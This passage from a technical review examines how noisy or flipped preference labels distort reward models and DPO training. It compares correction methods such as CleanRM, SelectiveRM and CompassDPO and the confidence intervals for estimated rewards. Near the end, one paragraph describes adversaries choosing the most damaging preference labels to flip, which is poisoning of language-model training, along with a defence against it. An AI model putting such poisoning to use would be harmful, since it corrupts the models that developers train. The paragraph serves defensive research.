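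*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes a different use of p̂. It replaces the probability of the preferred response with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, and does the same for the other response with the weights reversed. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between the two averages is 2p̂ − 1 times the original difference, so the loss becomes

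−log σ((2p̂ − 1)m).

The paper calls this geometric DPO. A tie (p̂ = 0.5) has no effect on training, whereas the smoothed loss would pull the two rewards together. For any p̂ above 0.5, the loss still keeps falling as the margin grows towards infinity. The method weights each pair but does not estimate the size of its reward gap.

The experiments used Google's PaLM 2 models, with the largest supplying the soft labels and the smallest trained on them. The experiments also added label flips to a dataset of plans for everyday tasks. For the methods that use soft labels, a flip replaced p̂ with 1 − p̂. The table gives win rates against the largest PaLM 2 model.

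| Flip rate | DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| 0.1 | 83.0% | 73.4% | 84.3% |
| 0.2 | 81.5% | 71.7% | 82.8% |
| 0.3 | 79.6% | 70.6% | 81.1% |

Conservative DPO had a lower win rate than ordinary DPO at every flip rate, but it was already seven points behind without any flips. As the flip rate rose from zero to 30%, the win rate fell by 3.6 points for DPO, 4.4 for geometric DPO and 5.3 for conservative DPO. Geometric DPO had the highest win rate throughout, but measured by this drop it was no more robust to flips than DPO.

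Conservative DPO was nevertheless the best of the three, on average, at predicting which response the AI judge would prefer. DPO's accuracy fell from 94% on the kind of pairs it was trained on to between 62% and 66% on pairs involving responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The paper concludes that estimating preferences well and generating good text are different goals. A model that fits the preferences accurately may still give its highest probability to a mediocre response if the starting model produced that response very often.

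The scale of the rewards may explain part of this. Smoothed rewards are smaller, so at the same β the tuned model stays closer to its starting point. The paper compared several values of β for DPO and geometric DPO but kept conservative DPO at DPO's usual setting. A lower β for conservative DPO might have narrowed the gap. Each setting also had only one training run, and the model that judged the results had supplied the training labels. In another test, with helpfulness and harmlessness data combined for training, conservative DPO beat DPO by one to two points. These results date from 2024, and *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* has since compared robust losses at several flip rates.

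### When ε is wrong

If the developer assumes a flip rate of e instead of the true ε, both the forward and the unbiased corrections settle where

σ(m) = (P − e)/(1 − 2e).

The table shows the estimated gaps when annotators really flip 20% of labels and there are plenty of labels on each pair.

| Assumed flip rate | True gap 0.5 | True gap 2 | True gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 0.30 | 0.99 | 1.32 |
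| 0.1 | 0.37 | 1.30 | 1.83 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 0.50 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 3.10 | Infinite |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | Infinite | Infinite |

Assuming too low a flip rate leaves some of the compression in place but still improves on no correction. Assuming too high a rate is more dangerous, because once the observed share of labels favoring one response exceeds 1 − e, where e is the assumed rate, no finite gap fits the data and the margin grows without limit. This happens first on the easiest pairs, where annotators agree most. It would happen even with perfectly clean labels. With an assumed rate of 0.1, every pair with a true gap above 2.2 would diverge. A low value is therefore safer when the rate is uncertain, especially with the unbiased correction, whose gradient does not vanish as the margin grows.

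The proofs by Natarajan and colleagues and by Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the flip rate is known, but in practice both groups tune it on held-out data. On Anthropic's dataset, Chowdhury and colleagues chose 0.1 because it gave the best accuracy on test labels. But accuracy depends only on the ranking, which is correct for every assumed rate in the table. So 0.1 worked well as a training setting, but it doesn't measure how often Anthropic's annotators made mistakes.

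## What can be done when the error rate is unknown or varies between comparisons?

The forward and unbiased corrections apply one flip rate to every pair, but real error rates vary with the annotator, the topic and how close the two responses are. Assigning annotators to pairs at random evens out the differences between annotators but not those between pairs.

Suppose every pair has a true reward gap of 2. Half the pairs differ in tone, and annotators flip 5% of those labels. The other half differ in medical accuracy, and annotators flip 35%. The average flip rate is 20%. With plenty of labels, the forward or unbiased correction would give these estimates:

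| Assumed flip rate | Estimated gap, tone | Estimated gap, medicine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 1.68 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 (the true average) | Infinite | 0.80 |
| 0.35 | Infinite | 2.00 |

No single error rate is right for both the tone pairs and the medical pairs. Correcting with the true average rate even widens the imbalance, because the estimated tone gap becomes infinite while the estimated medical gap stays below half its true size.

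### Why labels cannot reveal their own error rate

Example-dependent noise gives each pair x its own flip rate:

P(x) = ε(x) + (1 − 2ε(x))σ(Δ(x))

If 70% of labels favor the first response, the reward gap could be 0.85 with no flips, 1.10 with a flip rate of 10%, 1.61 with 20% or 3.7 with 29%. It could also be −1.61 if annotators flip 80% of labels on that pair. More labels would give a more precise estimate of the 70% but would not identify the flip rate.

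A constant flip rate ε is easier to estimate than one that varies between pairs, because the share of votes for the better response cannot exceed 1 − ε on any pair. If the data contain some very easy pairs, their vote shares reveal this ceiling. When every pair has its own ceiling, the easy pairs no longer reveal the ceiling for the others. With one label per pair, the developer also has to guess P(x) from similar pairs.

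The error rate ε(x) is not identifiable from the labels without a further assumption. Some methods assume that a few labels are known to be right, and others assume that models trained on the data are mostly right. A developer can also assume that similar responses should get similar rewards, or that pairs with very large losses should have less influence.

### A small set of trusted labels

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, assume that the developer has a small set of clean labels, for instance from expert checks. Their method uses ratings of single responses as good or bad, which companies can collect from likes and clicks. They leave comparisons to future work. Each response x has two error probabilities:

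μ(x) = P(recorded as bad | x is good)

ν(x) = P(recorded as good | x is bad)

Write ρ(x) for whichever of the two applies to a given response. The average loss from training on its noisy label is then

(1 − ρ(x)) · (loss on the right label) + ρ(x) · (loss on the wrong label).

Pan and colleagues conclude that the wrong label dominates the gradient when ρ(x) is high, so that the model memorizes errors. The formula supports a narrower claim. If the model gives the right label probability s, the logistic loss pushes it towards that label with an average strength of

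(1 − ρ)(1 − s) − ρs = 1 − ρ − s.

With ρ = 0.3, an undecided model (s = 0.5) still moves towards the right label, and the wrong label has the larger effect only once s exceeds 0.7. Error rates below one half therefore compress the rewards on average, as uniform flips do, but the ceiling differs between responses. Memorization instead results from having only one label per response.

To estimate the error rates, CleanRM trains a small network on embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents each response. The network outputs two estimates, μ̂ and ν̂, which convert the recorded label r (1 for good, 0 for bad) into a corrected value:

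r̂ = (r − ν̂)/(1 − μ̂ − ν̂)

With μ̂ = 0.1 and ν̂ = 0.3, a "good" record becomes 1.17 and a "bad" record becomes −0.5. These values have the right averages if the estimated rates are correct. Good responses average 0.9 × 1.17 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 1, and bad ones average 0.3 × 1.17 + 0.7 × (−0.5) = 0.

The network learns the rates by comparing the corrected labels with the trusted ones using optimal transport, which measures the smallest total distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. Each point is a response with its label, and two points are close if their responses have similar embeddings and similar labels. Suppose 80% of the trusted responses to a certain kind of prompt are good, but annotators recorded only 60% of the other responses as good. The network can reduce the total distance by raising μ̂ for that kind of prompt.

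The same example shows a gap in the theory, since different error rates can produce the same drop. Rates of μ = 0.25 and ν = 0 would turn 80% into 60%, but so would μ = 0.3 and ν = 0.2. The paper's proof that CleanRM finds the true rates assumes that the corrected labels match the trusted ones separately for good and for bad responses, which comes close to assuming the result. The rate should be easier to identify for comparisons. If a pair has the same flip rate whichever response is better, only a flip rate of one third can produce a drop from 80% to 60%.

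CleanRM then trains the reward model with the unbiased correction, using the estimated rates for each response. For a response recorded as good, the loss is

[(1 − ν̂) · ℓ(good) − μ̂ · ℓ(bad)]/(1 − μ̂ − ν̂),

where ℓ(good) and ℓ(bad) are the ordinary losses for the two labels. This equals the loss used in robust DPO when μ̂ and ν̂ are the same for every example and equal to each other.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets whose ratings they converted to good or bad. They kept 5% of the training labels as the trusted set and flipped some of the rest. The flip rates depended on the score from a reward model trained on the original labels. The table shows R² on unflipped test labels. A model that always predicts the average label scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

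| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Unbiased correction, one rate for all | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Forward correction, CleanRM's rates | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| TrainRef, the best rival | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating a rate for each response improved R² more than the choice of correction did. However, the version with one rate also forced μ and ν to be equal, which may explain part of the difference. A version with one μ and one ν for the whole dataset would show how much of the gain comes from letting the rates vary between responses.

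The advantage of the unbiased correction over the forward one is harder to explain. Pan and colleagues attribute it to bias in the forward correction, but with the right rates and enough data both corrections lead to the same rewards. Limited data or errors in the estimated rates may explain the difference. CleanRM also did worse than several other methods on mean absolute error, which penalises large mistakes less heavily. On HelpSteer its error was 0.163, compared with 0.076 for the best method.

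The results do not include a reward model trained on the trusted 5% alone, which would show how much the noisy 95% contributes. This comparison matters because all the methods added a small network to an existing reward model, and such a network may not need many labels. The simulated error rates also followed a reward model's score. That pattern should be fairly easy to learn from reward-model embeddings, but real errors may be less predictable.

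The better reward models led to safer language models. After reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the PKU-SafeRLHF data, Qwen3 8B gave safe answers to 79% of the prompts in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The figure was 67% with the uncorrected reward model and 75% with TrainRef.

A developer who uses this approach for preference labels needs a trusted set that includes close pairs as well as easy ones. Golden questions cover only easy pairs, and experts also disagree on close ones.

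### When trained models disagree with a label

If no trusted labels are available, the developer can check each label against the predictions of models trained on the noisy data. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained several reward models on the same preference data and averaged each pair's margin (the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's) across the models. They called this average preference strength. A strongly negative value means that the models consistently score the rejected response higher. They treated the labels of the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength as probably wrong and reversed them.

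This relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones among similar pairs, so that the models learn the majority view. It works well for random flips on easy pairs, but it can treat choice noise as error. For example, if similar pairs have a reward gap of 0.85, annotators pick the better response 70% of the time even when no labels are flipped. Good reward models will disagree with the other 30% of labels. If the developer reverses enough of those to change 20% of all the labels, the better response wins 90% of the time, and a reward model trained on the new labels will learn a gap of 2.2.

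Averaging over several models doesn't remove biases that they all learned from the same data. If most annotators favour long responses, the models will too. They will then flag the labels of the few annotators who preferred a better but shorter answer, and reversing those labels removes the evidence against the bias.

The same problem affects estimates of how many labels in a dataset are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports noise ratios for five public datasets. Each ratio is the share of labels flagged by Cleanlab, an open-source library that uses a model's predictions to find suspicious labels.

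| Dataset | Labels | Flagged | Estimated noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

The paper doesn't specify which model made the predictions. It lists 321,600 labels for HH-RLHF, exactly twice the dataset's 160,800 training pairs, so the team seems to have split each pair into two separate responses before checking the labels with Cleanlab. The response the annotator chose would have been labelled good and the other bad.

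Splitting the pairs creates disagreement even if every annotator is right. Suppose annotators always choose the better of two responses drawn at random. A response that is better than 60% of the others will still lose 40% of its comparisons and receive the label "bad" each time. Someone who could judge the quality of single responses perfectly, but couldn't see what each was compared with, would disagree with 25% of the labels. Choice noise would raise that figure.

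This could explain why the two datasets built from comparisons have noise ratios of 39% and 48%, while the three with ratings of single responses have ratios below 7%. The 39% for HH-RLHF is therefore a poor estimate of how often its annotators made mistakes. Wu's figure for the same dataset is 10% to 15%. A low ratio doesn't prove that the labels are accurate either, since the model and the annotators may share a bias.

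### Similar responses, similar labels

The optimal-transport paper's main proposal is SelectiveRM, a training method that needs no trusted labels. It assumes that responses with similar embeddings deserve similar rewards, so a label that conflicts with the labels of similar responses is probably wrong.

SelectiveRM compares the recorded labels with the reward model's current predictions. It measures the mismatch between a label and a prediction as the difference between the two plus the squared distance between the embeddings of their responses. Ordinary optimal transport must match every label, including the wrong ones, but SelectiveRM matches only a share κ of them and leaves out those with the largest mismatch. The reward model then learns from the matched labels, and the process repeats with its new predictions.

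A developer using SelectiveRM has to choose κ, and the best value in the experiments was roughly one minus the share of flipped labels. Pan and colleagues estimate that share with Cleanlab, so any error in the estimate changes how much data SelectiveRM discards. On HH-RLHF, this rule would discard 39% of the labels, including many correct ones.

On the three datasets with low noise ratios, after 20% of the training labels were flipped, SelectiveRM raised R² from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer, from 0.395 to 0.461 on UltraFeedback and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF. In the later CleanRM experiments, where error rates varied between responses, SelectiveRM reached 0.286, 0.458 and 0.769, nearly as good as TrainRef, which used trusted labels.

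Leaving labels out seems to matter more than the distance between embeddings, since a version that ignored that distance still reached 0.279, 0.450 and 0.751. This is puzzling because, without embeddings, nothing in the cost function as described stops the method from matching a label to the prediction for an unrelated response.

The assumption about similarity can fail in two ways. First, two answers to a medical question may differ only in the dose, so their embeddings are almost the same even though one answer is dangerous. Second, annotators may make the same mistake on a group of similar responses, such as confident but false answers. A correct label in that group would then look like an outlier, and SelectiveRM would drop it. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that systematic errors could make the method fail.

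### Limiting the influence of suspicious pairs

Some methods limit how much any one pair can affect training instead of estimating error rates. Distributionally robust optimization trains a model to do well on a range of datasets that resemble the observed one. Dr.DPO applies this idea to DPO to protect it against outliers and unusually large errors.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed that when DPO runs for three passes over the data, a small share of the training pairs ends up supplying most of the gradient, while accuracy on held-out pairs stalls or falls. *CompassDPO* counters this with a two-step adjustment to the loss within each batch.

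The first step looks for pairs on which the model disagrees with the label. For each pair, CompassDPO computes the DPO loss for the label as recorded, ℓ(m), and for the reversed label, ℓ(−m). The difference ℓ(m) − ℓ(−m) is simply −m, so the pairs that would gain most from a reversal are those with the most negative margins. CompassDPO selects a few of them and gives each a weight w between 0 and 1:

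loss = (1 − w)ℓ(m) + wℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + wm

CompassDPO applies label smoothing with a different weight w for each pair. Most pairs have w = 0 and keep the ordinary loss, while w = 1 would reverse the label completely. The average weight in a batch can't exceed 0.3. The smoothing starts only after 30% of training is complete, because early margins are unreliable.

In the second step, CompassDPO takes the 30% of pairs in the batch with the largest losses and lowers those losses part of the way to the 70th percentile. These pairs still contribute to training, but with a smaller gradient. The method treats all large losses alike, whether they come from wrong labels or from correct labels on pairs that are difficult for the model.

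CompassDPO has no parameter that a developer could read as an error rate. Its weights depend on the current model and on the other pairs in the batch, so no formula relates the final margins to the true reward gaps. This is a problem for a developer who wants to interpret the rewards, though it may not matter to one who needs only a well-behaved language model.

Liu and colleagues compared six methods by training Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, on about 27,000 safety comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. They flipped up to 30% of the labels at random. The table gives each model's win rate as judged by GPT-4.1 mini, followed in brackets by the share of its responses that the safety classifier MD-Judge rated unsafe.

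| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% (57.1%) | 45.1% (60.8%) | 43.2% (66.3%) | 41.8% (69.1%) |
| Robust DPO | 46.5% (57.8%) | 46.3% (59.0%) | 44.1% (60.9%) | 43.0% (65.7%) |
| Conservative DPO | 45.3% (60.3%) | 44.4% (66.2%) | 43.9% (67.0%) | 42.7% (71.3%) |
| IPO | 45.3% (61.7%) | 43.6% (62.5%) | 43.4% (65.9%) | 42.2% (68.8%) |
| Dr.DPO | 57.4% (17.0%) | 56.6% (19.9%) | 54.8% (24.6%) | 52.9% (32.0%) |
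| CompassDPO | 59.9% (13.0%) | 58.2% (17.0%) | 56.5% (18.9%) | 55.1% (22.1%) |

CompassDPO had the best results at every flip rate, with Dr.DPO close behind. With 30% of labels flipped, CompassDPO still did far better than ordinary DPO with no labels flipped. CompassDPO and Dr.DPO also scored much better than the other methods on a second safety classifier.

But most of CompassDPO's lead over DPO existed before any labels were flipped. As the flip rate rose to 30%, CompassDPO's win rate fell by 4.8 points, the largest drop among the six methods, while DPO's fell by only 2.4. However, DPO had improved less on the untrained model, which already won 40.2% of the time, so the flips erased about 60% of DPO's gain and about 24% of CompassDPO's. Whether CompassDPO is unusually robust to flips therefore depends on the measure, but it clearly improves the model more than DPO does on this dataset.

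Errors in the original labels could explain part of the lead when no flips are added, but other explanations seem at least as likely. On larger models, robust DPO also beat ordinary DPO easily without added flips, by 13 points on Llama 3 8B. Both leads could come from how far each method moves the model from its starting point. When Liu and colleagues tested the two steps of CompassDPO separately, limiting large losses helped more than adjusting suspicious labels. This suggests that handling wrong labels is not the main source of the benefit.

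Different settings for CompassDPO were also checked on the same test data used for the comparison, which may have favoured it slightly. Flipped labels were tested only on Pythia, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds for stronger models.

An adversary who can flip labels will choose the most damaging ones instead of flipping at random. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose a defence for models whose log-probabilities are linear in their parameters, up to normalisation. In such a model, the damage from flipping a pair depends on how much the features of the two responses differ, and not on which response the label favours. The developer can therefore rank all pairs by potential damage before training, without knowing which labels are wrong, and remove the top K or reduce their weight. If the adversary flipped at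 most K labels, the tuned model provably stays within a certain distance of one trained on clean data. In a test with 160,000 pairs, of which an attack had flipped the 30% with the most potential for damage, removal reduced this distance, measured by KL divergence, from 0.155 to 0.018. Against a different attack, aimed at a particular target model, the improvement over a comparable baseline was only 9%. The defence also removes the pairs whose responses differ most, many of which may be easy to judge and correctly labelled. Setting K too high discards more of this good data, but the guarantee no longer holds if K is below the number of flipped labels.

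## How does a noise model change the uncertainty attached to a reward?

If the developer ignores flipped labels, the estimated reward gap will be too small and the interval around it too narrow. A noise model can correct both, and the corrected interval is usually much wider.

### Random labels and uncertain rewards

Even a developer who knew the reward gap exactly could not predict the next label with certainty. At a gap of 2, a careful annotator picks the worse response 12% of the time. More data reduces the developer's uncertainty about the gap but doesn't change that error rate. Machine-learning papers call the randomness of labels "aleatoric" and the uncertainty about the reward "epistemic".

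*Judging with Confidence* (2025), which trains AI judges to predict the share of people who prefer a response, gives the formula for the simplest case. If a share p of labels favours the first response, the average of m independent labels has variance p(1 − p)/m. With p = 73%, a single label has a standard deviation of 44 percentage points. Averaging 100 labels reduces this to 4.4 points for the average, although each individual label remains as random as before.

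*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in rewards, splits the variance of a label into disagreement between reward models and choice noise. Suppose two reward models fit the data equally well, but one gives the first response a 60% chance of winning and the other gives it 90%. The average is 75%, so the label has a variance of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Disagreement between the models contributes 0.0225, which more data would remove. The other 0.165 is choice noise. Neither part includes the error from assuming the wrong noise model.

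### One pair with 100 labels

The standard error of an estimate is the standard deviation it would have over many datasets of the same size. A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. For a reward gap, the standard error depends on the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probability of a label responds to the gap, relative to the label's randomness. One label carries

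I = (dP/dΔ)²/(P(1 − P)),

and n independent labels give a standard error of 1/√(nI).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, dP/dΔ equals P(1 − P), so the information is also P(1 − P). It is highest, at 0.25, when the two responses have equal rewards. For rewards that depend on many features, Liu and colleagues note in their statistical survey that the most informative comparisons have a large difference in features but an uncertain outcome. If labels flip with probability ε, dP/dΔ falls to (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)).

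For a pair with a true gap of 2 and a flip rate of 20%, the better response should get 72.8% of the labels. If 100 labels split in exactly that proportion, the two models give very different results. The first row shows the result for 100 labels without flips.

| Labels and model | Estimated gap | Information per label | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flips, Bradley–Terry | 2.00 | 0.105 | 0.31 | 1.40 to 2.60 |
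| 20% flipped, Bradley–Terry | 0.99 | 0.198 | 0.22 | 0.55 to 1.43 |
| 20% flipped, flip model with ε = 0.2 | 2.00 | 0.020 | 0.71 | 0.62 to 3.38 |

Ignoring the flips gives an interval that excludes the true gap. Over many datasets of this size, the interval would contain the true gap about 2% of the time instead of 95%. It is also narrower than the interval from clean labels, because under Bradley–Terry a 73% majority implies a close pair, and labels on close pairs are the most informative. Collecting more labels makes the problem worse by narrowing the interval around the wrong value. With 10,000 labels, it would run from 0.94 to 1.03.

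The flip model uses the same labels, so the share has the same sampling error of 4.4 points. But under this model every gap, however large, produces a share between 20% and 80%, so a small error in the share becomes a large error in the gap. One extra percentage point in the share raises the Bradley–Terry estimate by 0.05 and the flip model's estimate by 0.16. To match the precision of clean labels at this gap, a developer needs 5.2 times as many labels, compared with 2.8 times for a near-tie.

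Even the interval from 0.62 to 3.38 understates how large the gap could be. The share itself has an interval from 64.1% to 81.6%, but under the flip model no gap can produce a share above 80%. Converting the ends of that interval to gaps therefore gives a lower limit of 1.02 and no upper limit. In about 6% of datasets of this size, 80 or more labels would favour the better response, and the flip model would have no finite estimate of the gap. An upper limit would have to come from labels on other pairs or from a prior on the size of rewards.

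### When the flip rate is also uncertain

The example so far assumes the developer knew that ε was 0.2. The developer could not have learned this from the 100 labels, because a gap of 0.99 with no flips fits them just as well.

Fisher information expresses this exactly. When a model has to learn ε as well, the information left for the gap is

I_ΔΔ − I_Δε²/I_εε,

where I_ΔΔ is the information about the gap if ε were known, I_εε is the information about ε if the gap were known, and I_Δε measures how far the two parameters have the same effect on the labels. For this pair the result is 0.020 − 0.243²/2.93 = 0. Both parameters affect the labels only through the single share P, so nothing remains to tell them apart, and the standard error is infinite.

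The developer has to estimate ε from other data, and any error in it carries over to the estimated gap. Suppose 100 golden questions with certain answers give a flip rate of 20%, with a standard error of 4 points. Near this value, each extra point in the assumed flip rate raises the estimated gap by 0.12, so the uncertainty about ε contributes 0.48 to the gap's standard error. Combined with the 0.71 from the labels (the variances add), this makes 0.86, and the interval widens to between 0.32 and 3.68. Even with unlimited labels for the pair, the interval would still run from 1.05 to 2.95, because the estimate of ε would be no more precise.

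### Labels from the same annotator

These standard errors assume independent labels. In a real dataset each annotator labels many pairs, and someone careless on one pair is probably careless on the next. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of labels per annotator, and ρ is the correlation between two labels from the same person.

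Suppose ten annotators each label the same ten pairs, all with a gap of 2. They come from a population in which half the people never flip and half flip 40% of labels, so the average flip rate is again 20%. Those who never flip pick the better response 88% of the time, and the others pick it 58% of the time. These differences account for 12% of the variance of a label, so ρ = 0.12 and the design effect is about 2.1. The 100 labels therefore carry about as much information as 49 independent ones, and the flip model's interval widens to between 0.02 and 3.98. However many labels these ten people gave, the total would carry no more information than 85 independent labels. A model that estimates each person's reliability, like Crowd-BT, could recover some of the lost information.

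Different annotators may also make correlated errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could shift the judgements of everyone exposed to them. With 200 raters in each cluster and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so 1,000 raters count as about 48 independent ones. The correlation is hypothetical, since nobody has measured it among annotators of preference data. If the conditions shift everyone's judgements in the same direction, they create a bias, which a wider interval does not correct.

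*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows how much the choice of cluster can matter. Seven annotators each cast 20 votes comparing stories by reasoning models with stories by ordinary ones. The researchers first used a bootstrap, repeating the calculation on random resamples of the story pairs. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o on overall preference in at least 99.9% of resamples, but the advantage was no longer statistically significant once the researchers also modelled differences between annotators. Seven people are too few to show how much annotators in general favour either model, however many stories they read.

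### Confidence intervals when sharpness varies

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derive intervals for a reward model that also learns who labels well. They make sharpness a function of the annotator's context x, such as age, education and familiarity with chatbots:

P = σ(s(x)Δ), with s(x) = ψ₀(x) + γᵀψ(x)

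Sharpness is a weighted sum of the annotator's characteristics, where the vector ψ(x) lists the characteristics and γ gives their weights. It can be negative, for an annotator who tends to choose the worse response. The reward is also a weighted sum, θᵀφ, where φ is a fixed list of numbers that represents the prompt and response, and θ gives the weights.

The term ψ₀ has a fixed weight of 1, which removes the ambiguity of scale between sharpness and reward. Liu and her co-authors' condition for identifiability, that ψ₀ is not zero everywhere, is not quite sufficient, because the ambiguity returns if some combination of the other characteristics reproduces ψ₀. Their later assumption that enough information about θ remains after estimating γ rules out this case.

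The log-likelihood has a single peak in θ if γ is fixed, and in γ if θ is fixed, but not necessarily in both together. The algorithm therefore alternates between one gradient step on the reward weights and one on the sharpness weights. If it starts close enough to the true values and the two sets of weights do not interact too strongly, the error from stopping early shrinks geometrically. The remaining squared error is proportional to 1/n.

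The information left for the reward weights has the same form as it did for the gap with an unknown flip rate:

I_θθ − I_θγ I_γγ⁻¹ I_γθ

The subtracted term is the information lost by estimating sharpness from the same labels. For example, if I_θθ = 4 and the other entries are 1, the remaining information is 3, and the standard error is 15% larger than if sharpness were known. A model that fixes everyone's sharpness at 1 omits this term, so its intervals are narrower.

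Liu and colleagues checked the intervals in 2,000 simulated trials with three reward weights and two sharpness weights. Coverage is the share of 95% intervals that contain the true value.

| Labels | Coverage, weights | Average length, weights | Coverage, rewards of four responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95.8% | 2.55 | 91.7% to 94.3% |
| 400 | 94.8% | 1.64 | 92.2% to 92.3% |
| 600 | 95.2% | 1.26 | 94.9% to 95.3% |

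Coverage for the weights is close to 95% throughout, but the intervals for rewards are slightly too narrow until there are 600 labels. The true weights lie between 0.25 and 0.5, so an interval 1.26 long often cannot establish a weight's sign. This is partly because the setup is demanding. The formula for sharpness is negative for half the simulated annotators, so they tend to choose the worse response. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training would struggle badly with such data. But the simulated labels follow the fitted model exactly, and none of them are flips. Flips would put a ceiling on agreement that no value of sharpness reproduces.

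### The intervals on real data

To test on real annotators, Liu and her co-authors turned the ratings in PRISM into 42,306 comparisons and trained on 80% of them. The features were 2,048 numbers from OPT-1.3B, a small language model. Sharpness varied with many annotator characteristics. Being aged 35 to 44 had a coefficient of 0.188 relative to the baseline group, with an interval from 0.183 to 0.192. The coefficient for fluent English was 0.009 (0.004 to 0.014), and the coefficient for being unsure whether one had directly used a language model was −0.079.

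I think the intervals for these coefficients are too narrow. The theory assumes independent comparisons, but 1,500 people each supplied about 28, and several can come from one set of ratings. With a correlation of 0.1 within annotators, the design effect would be 3.7, so standard errors would nearly double and the interval for English fluency would include zero.

The intervals look too narrow even for independent labels. A label carries information about an age group's coefficient only if the annotator belongs to that group, and then at most Δ²/4 units. Even if every annotator were between 35 and 44, an interval as narrow as the one for that group would require typical reward gaps Δ above 4. The four example rewards in the paper range from −0.1 to 1.4, so no two differ by more than 1.5.

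Demographic groups may also be too coarse, because two people with the same profile get the same sharpness however differently they label. Raj treats it as an open, testable question whether demographic characteristics can explain the differences between individuals in PRISM.

The interval assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of these 2,048 fixed features. If it isn't, the interval describes uncertainty about the best weighted sum, not about the reward. Developers usually fine-tune the whole network, so the features also depend on the labels, and the formula omits that source of error. The theory also assumes that the number of weights stays fixed as the data grow, but here there are only about 34,000 training comparisons for 2,048 weights, or fewer than 17 per weight.

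### The missing covariance

To test whether one response is better than another, Liu and colleagues add the variances of the two estimated rewards. They justify this by noting that two different language models wrote the responses, so the texts are independent given the prompt. But the uncertainty comes from the estimated weights θ, and both rewards use the same weights. With Σ for the covariance matrix of those weights, the variance of the difference is

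(φ₀ − φ₁)ᵀΣ(φ₀ − φ₁) = φ₀ᵀΣφ₀ + φ₁ᵀΣφ₁ − 2φ₀ᵀΣφ₁.

Adding the variances leaves out the last term, the covariance. Two answers to the same prompt probably have similar features, so their covariance is usually positive and the published intervals are too wide. The paper also offers a formula for dependent responses, but it assumes the worst possible correlation and gives an even wider interval.

Ignoring the correlation between the errors in two rewards can make the interval for their difference much too wide. In one example, two film reviews have estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the difference runs from −1.138 to 1.183. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, the correct interval would extend only 0.37 on each side instead of 1.16. It would still include zero for these reviews, but might not for many other pairs. The paper's other example, a pair of cocktail recipes,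 has an interval of almost exactly the same width. That would make sense if most of the variance came from features that all responses share, because their contribution cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

Liu and her co-authors used these intervals to compare two language models, Zephyr and Dolly, on 805 prompts. A response won if the interval excluded zero, and otherwise the pair counted as a tie. Zephyr's win rate was 50.4%, or six more wins than losses. The models may have been that close under this reward model, but overly wide intervals would also push the win rate towards 50% by turning wins into ties. The researchers present the comparison as an illustration of the method, not as a verdict on the models.

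### Choosing a response by its lower bound

Error bars also matter in best-of-N selection, because the response with the highest estimated reward often ranks first by luck. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with two options, one worth 1 and measured many times, the other worth 0 and measured once with a standard deviation of 1. The worse option gets the higher estimate about 16% of the time, no matter how precisely the better option is measured. A rule known as pessimism reduces this error by picking the option with the highest lower confidence bound. With 100 measurements of the better option and 95% intervals, the error rate falls to 0.3%. However, the rule can also reject a poorly measured option that is actually better.

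Liu and colleagues applied this rule to responses from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and scored the selected responses with a separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B. They also prove that the expected loss relative to the best candidate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, and depends on how well the training data cover the best responses.

| Candidates per prompt | Highest estimate | Highest lower bound |
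|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

Pessimism raised the score by 0.7% to 2.2%. It also helped in 12 of 15 comparisons in which both rules included an extra penalty, such as one for differing too much from the original model. The paper gives no error bars for these scores, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

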